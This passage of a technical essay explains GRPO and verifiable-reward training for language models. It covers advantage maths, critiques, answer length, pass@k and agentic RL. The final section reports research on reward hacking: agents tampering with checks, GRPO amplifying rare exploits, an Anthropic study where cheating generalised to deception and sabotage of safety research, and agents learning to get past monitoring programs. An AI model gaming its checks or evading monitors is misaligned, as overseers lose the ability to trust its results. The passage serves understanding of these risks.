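3. It calculates each answer's advantage: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, with PPO's clipping and a KL penalty.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if the correct answer finds the right tariff in one sentence and apologises in the next, the tokens in both sentences get 1.73.

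GRPO resembles REINFORCE leave-one-out in using the other answers as a baseline, but dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. A question the model answers correctly one time in 16 gets about twice the weight of one it answers correctly half the time. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. DAPO, a variant used in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), leaves such groups out. With 16 answers per question, as DeepSeek used, a model with a 1% chance of success gets all 16 wrong 85% of the time.

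PPO would also need a value network about as large as the policy. The supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains that it is hard for this network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common setting, but came close when DeepSeek turned off bootstrapping. Ahmadian and colleagues had found the same weakness in PPO with reward models.

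The KL penalty has also become much weaker. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. For rewards of 0 and 1, the earlier formula gives the best policy's odds of a correct answer as the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^(1/β), which is now e^1000, or about 10^434. This is only a guide, because GRPO rescales the rewards. In principle, the best policy could almost always write an answer that the reference policy would practically never write. But training can find that answer only if the model writes it at least once. Wu and colleagues proved that a strong penalty reduces the need to explore, but their theorem contains the same factor, so it gives no useful guarantee here.

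DeepSeek sampled a very large number of answers instead of exploring deliberately. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. That is about 5.3 million answers in total, more than any rater could have judged.

### Whether this is still reinforcement learning

In *RL in Name Only* (2025, revised February 2026), Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue that GRPO solves a contextual bandit problem and amounts to a form of supervised training. They object to the assumptions that the state is only the text so far, so each action only adds a token to it, and that every token gets an equal share of the credit for the final reward.

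Treating the whole answer as one arm leaves the best policy unchanged, as it did in RLHF. Samineni and colleagues go further and simplify GRPO's update in four steps:

1. Drop the KL penalty, which earlier work had found to have little effect.
2. Assume that the policy has changed too little for clipping to matter.
3. Since all tokens in an answer have the same advantage, move it outside the sum over tokens.
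4. Separate the correct answers from the wrong ones.

For one question, what remains is

update = A⁺ × (sum over correct answers of the average of ρ × ∇ ln π per token) + A⁻ × (the same for wrong answers),

where A⁺ is positive, A⁻ is negative and ρ is the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a token. Supervised fine-tuning raises ln π for the tokens of a given text. The first term therefore trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and the second trains it to avoid its wrong ones.

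Samineni and colleagues describe a simplified version of this, which they call "filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning". It draws new answers from the current model, uses the verifier to sort them into right and wrong, and discards groups that are all right or all wrong. Each correct answer then gets a weight of 0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. In the group of four, with one correct answer and three wrong ones, these fixed weights add up to −1, while GRPO's weights of 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one add up to zero.

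The derivation is sound under its assumptions, but the method could just as well count as reinforcement learning. REINFORCE would use the same weights, 0.5 and −0.5, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a constant baseline of 0.5. The method also keeps drawing new answers and learns from the wrong ones, whereas ordinary supervised learning has a fixed dataset and does not learn from wrong answers. The more useful finding is that GRPO's calculation of advantages may be unnecessary. Samineni and colleagues tested this on several models with two tasks: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

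| Model | Test | GRPO | Filtered, right and wrong answers | Filtered, right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 92.1% | 91.5% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 83.7% | not reported |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.2% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 71.4% | 65.9% | 53.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 37.7% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Countdown | 56.0% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
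| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 34.0% | 49.4% | 48.6% |

The methods score similarly on GSM8K. With about 1,000 test questions, the choice of questions alone typically produces differences of around 1.2 points, so the 0.6-point gap for Qwen3-8B is not evidence that either method is better. The 5.5-point gap on Countdown is too large to explain this way, although a different random seed might change it. GRPO gives more weight to questions that the model rarely solves, which could have helped on Countdown, where the model started near zero, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

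On MATH-500, the simpler method scores 15 points higher than GRPO, which falls below the 40.8% that the model achieved before training. All the models in this row were trained on GSM8K, so the test measures transfer to harder problems. Samineni and colleagues describe both gaps as slight. Their results show that the simpler method is competitive with GRPO across these tasks, but not that the two are equivalent on each one.

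Training only on wrong answers scored zero on Countdown but reached 76.0% on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, nearly as high as GRPO. If a model already finds some right answers, making the wrong ones less likely leaves more probability for the right ones.

GRPO doesn't have to give every token equal credit either. DeepSeekMath also tested a version in which a second network scores each step of the reasoning, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards. If three steps have normalised scores of 1, −1 and 0.5, their tokens get advantages of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. This version did better than rewarding only the final answer, but it requires a learned reward model again. An early abstract of *RL in Name Only* says that the paper criticises the usual formulation, and that reinforcement learning in a broader sense could still be a great tool for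 language models.

### Why the answers get longer

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model checked its work more often and tried alternative approaches. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to use more thinking time, but Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth in length mainly to a flaw in the formula.

The version of GRPO in DeepSeekMath divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. In the group of four, this has the following effect:

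| | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, advantage per token | 0.0173 | 0.0043 |
| Wrong answer, advantage per token | −0.0058 | −0.0014 |

Training reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones. It also penalizes wrong answers less when they are long, which pushes the model toward longer answers on problems it can't solve.

On Countdown, the average length of the 1.5-billion-weight model's wrong answers first fell and then rose substantially, while its correct answers lengthened only slightly. When Samineni and colleagues trained only on correct answers, neither kind lengthened much. This fits their explanation, but the formula still divided by length. A direct test would keep training on the wrong answers and remove the division. DAPO removes it by averaging over all the tokens in a group instead of over each answer separately.

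The bias probably doesn't fully explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer. When DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, accuracy jumped along with length, so at least some of the longer answers were useful. The formula in the DeepSeek-R1 paper also treats the answer as a single action and shows no division by length. The supplement suggests another reason for the growth. PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, which may discourage long answers, whereas GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward.

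### New solutions or better odds for old ones

A model that learns only from its own answers may not gain any abilities it didn't already have. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

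Suppose the help desk's test has two kinds of bill in equal numbers. Before training, the model gets the first kind right 10% of the time and the second 2%. Afterwards, it gets the first kind right 90% of the time and the second never:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if the help desk sends the first answer it gets, but the original model would be better if the company could check 256 answers and send a correct one.

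Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics with models of 7 to 32 billion weights, and also in programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained one. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

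With hundreds of attempts, a model could also get some numerical answers right by guessing, so the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass every test.

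Two other results also suggest that the original model could already produce these solutions. The original model solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, but this test covered only two problems with 16 solutions each, so it adds little evidence.

Other settings didn't change the result. Drawing 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 helped slightly, and making the trained model's output more random recovered only part of the loss. Six training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out, all left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the original model's pass@256. A model trained instead on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did better than its original model at every number of attempts. This suggests that the limit was the source of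 the answers rather than the size of the network.

DeepSeekMath had already reported that reinforcement learning made the most common answer among a model's samples correct more often, but did not improve pass@k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same with models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights.

Whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts the original model gets. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution. Suppose a bill needs 20 corrections and the model makes each one correctly 60% of the time. It gets the whole bill right about once in 27,000 attempts, so a set of 256 attempts would include a fully correct bill only about 1% of the time. If training on simpler bills raises the success rate for each correction to 95%, the model gets the whole bill right 36% of the time. The complete solution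 is then new for practical purposes, even though the original model could already make each correction.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that RLVR improves a model's performance on smaller tasks it can already solve and combines them into reasoning that was absent before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues about standard training, since a problem the model never answers correctly gives it nothing to learn from. But it argues that a curriculum, which orders the training problems so that the model builds up to the hard ones, can extend the range of problems the model solves. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks and reported solutions to problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had.

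According to Samineni and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) improved Qwen models with random rewards, which makes gains on these models harder to interpret. They explain the improvement by saying that exact advantages matter little, but their own method still depends on which answers are correct, and random rewards don't contain that information. The gain must come from something else in the training or from what the model had already learned, and other model families may not show it. Researchers therefore need a random-reward control before they can attribute an improvement in Qwen to the verifier.

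The evidence most strongly supports the limited claim that standard RLVR, on models of up to 32 billion weights, mostly makes existing solutions more likely and can make rare ones disappear. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would overcome this, and later work suggests that the choice of problems matters at least as much. Yue and colleagues also suggested letting models interact with an environment over several turns, which would give them information that wasn't in their training data or the prompt.

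### Tools and customers who reply

Suppose the help desk's model can now look up accounts, change tariffs and exchange several messages with a customer. A customer writes that the bill is too high. The cause is either a wrong tariff or a duplicate charge, each equally likely, and only the account shows which. Any sequence of actions fixed in advance repairs at most half of these cases, while a policy that looks up the account before choosing a repair can fix all of them.

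The description of an answer as one arm doesn't fit an agent that acts over many steps. While a model writes a single answer, the only changes between tokens are those it causes itself. An agent receives new information between its actions, so choosing all of them at the start is worse than choosing each one when its turn comes.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the change as a move from a decision problem with one step to a partially observable one with many:

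| | Single answers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The situation in the world, which changes |
| What the model sees | Everything in the state | Incomplete observations |
| Actions | Text | Text, tool calls and other operations |
| Transitions | The episode ends | Uncertain, depending on state and action |
| Reward | One score | A score for the task, possibly with smaller ones along the way |
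| Horizon | One | More than one |

At the help desk, the hidden state includes the customer's patience and any changes another employee has made to the account. The software doesn't have the transition probabilities, such as the chance the customer gives up after a third question.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish text from actions that retrieve information or alter something, and they assume that text leaves the environment unchanged. That assumption works for notes the model writes to itself, but a message to a customer can change the state, for example by falsely promising a refund.

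Giving every step the same credit is a bigger problem in long episodes. Suppose a repair takes 12 steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. Then 28% of episodes succeed. A failed episode contains on average 1.7 wrong steps and 10.3 right ones, and GRPO lowers the probability of all 12. Over many episodes, GRPO still favours the right steps, because they also occur in every success. With its scaling, the average advantage is about 0.07 for a right step and −0.63 for a wrong one. But every step gets 1.59 in a successful episode and −0.63 in a failed one, so the signal in favour of a right step is small compared with the noise.

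The group comparison also becomes less reliable. Sixteen answers to a mathematics question differ only in what the model wrote, but 16 attempts to help a customer may also differ in how the customer reacts or whether the billing system is working. If one episode in a group of four succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1.73 even if it succeeded by luck. The help desk couldn't form a group with live customers, so it would need a simulator.

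Rewards for smaller steps, which Zhang and colleagues include in their model, give earlier feedback. The help-desk agent could receive a small reward for looking up the account and a larger one for correcting the tariff. But the agent may then learn to collect these rewards without finishing the task, as with the targets in the boat race.

The other half of the critique by Samineni and colleagues still applies to agents. Their derivation relies on equal credit across steps and a reward of 0 or 1, but not on the predictable way a text grows. An agent trained with the same credit for every step of a successful episode is therefore still learning to imitate its own successes, however uncertain the environment. To make better use of the states it passes through, it needs a way to judge intermediate steps.

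Slow checks are another obstacle. A program can compare two numbers almost instantly, but checking a change to a large piece of software may take much longer. DeepSeek gave this as its reason for not applying reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale in DeepSeek-R1. The model scored 49.2% on a test of real programming tasks, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Checks that agents exploit

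A model that only writes an answer can exploit gaps in what the check covers. An agent that can edit files or change settings may also be able to tamper with whatever determines its score. The check is then part of the state that the agent's actions can change.

GRPO may reinforce such exploits most strongly on tasks that are too hard for the model. If a model never solves a task honestly but tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts, and the exploit always works, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain at least one exploit. The other groups give no learning signal, because all their rewards are zero. In a group with exactly one exploit, the exploit gets an advantage of 3.87 and each honest attempt gets −0.26. Choosing harder problems to extend what a model can do therefore also strengthens the reinforcement of any exploit it finds in the check.

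In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real training environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, including through deception and attempts to sabotage AI safety research. Ordinary preference-based training afterwards improved its behaviour in conversations, but problems remained when it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the study provides little evidence of how often a model would discover these methods by itself.

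Exploits also make it harder to measure what an agent can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. (This differs from the number of decisions in an episode.) In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if tasks completed by cheating counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

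Evaluators can read suspicious attempts and decide how to count them. In a training run with millions of attempts, another program has to do most of that work, and if its output affects the reward, the agent can learn to get past that program too.
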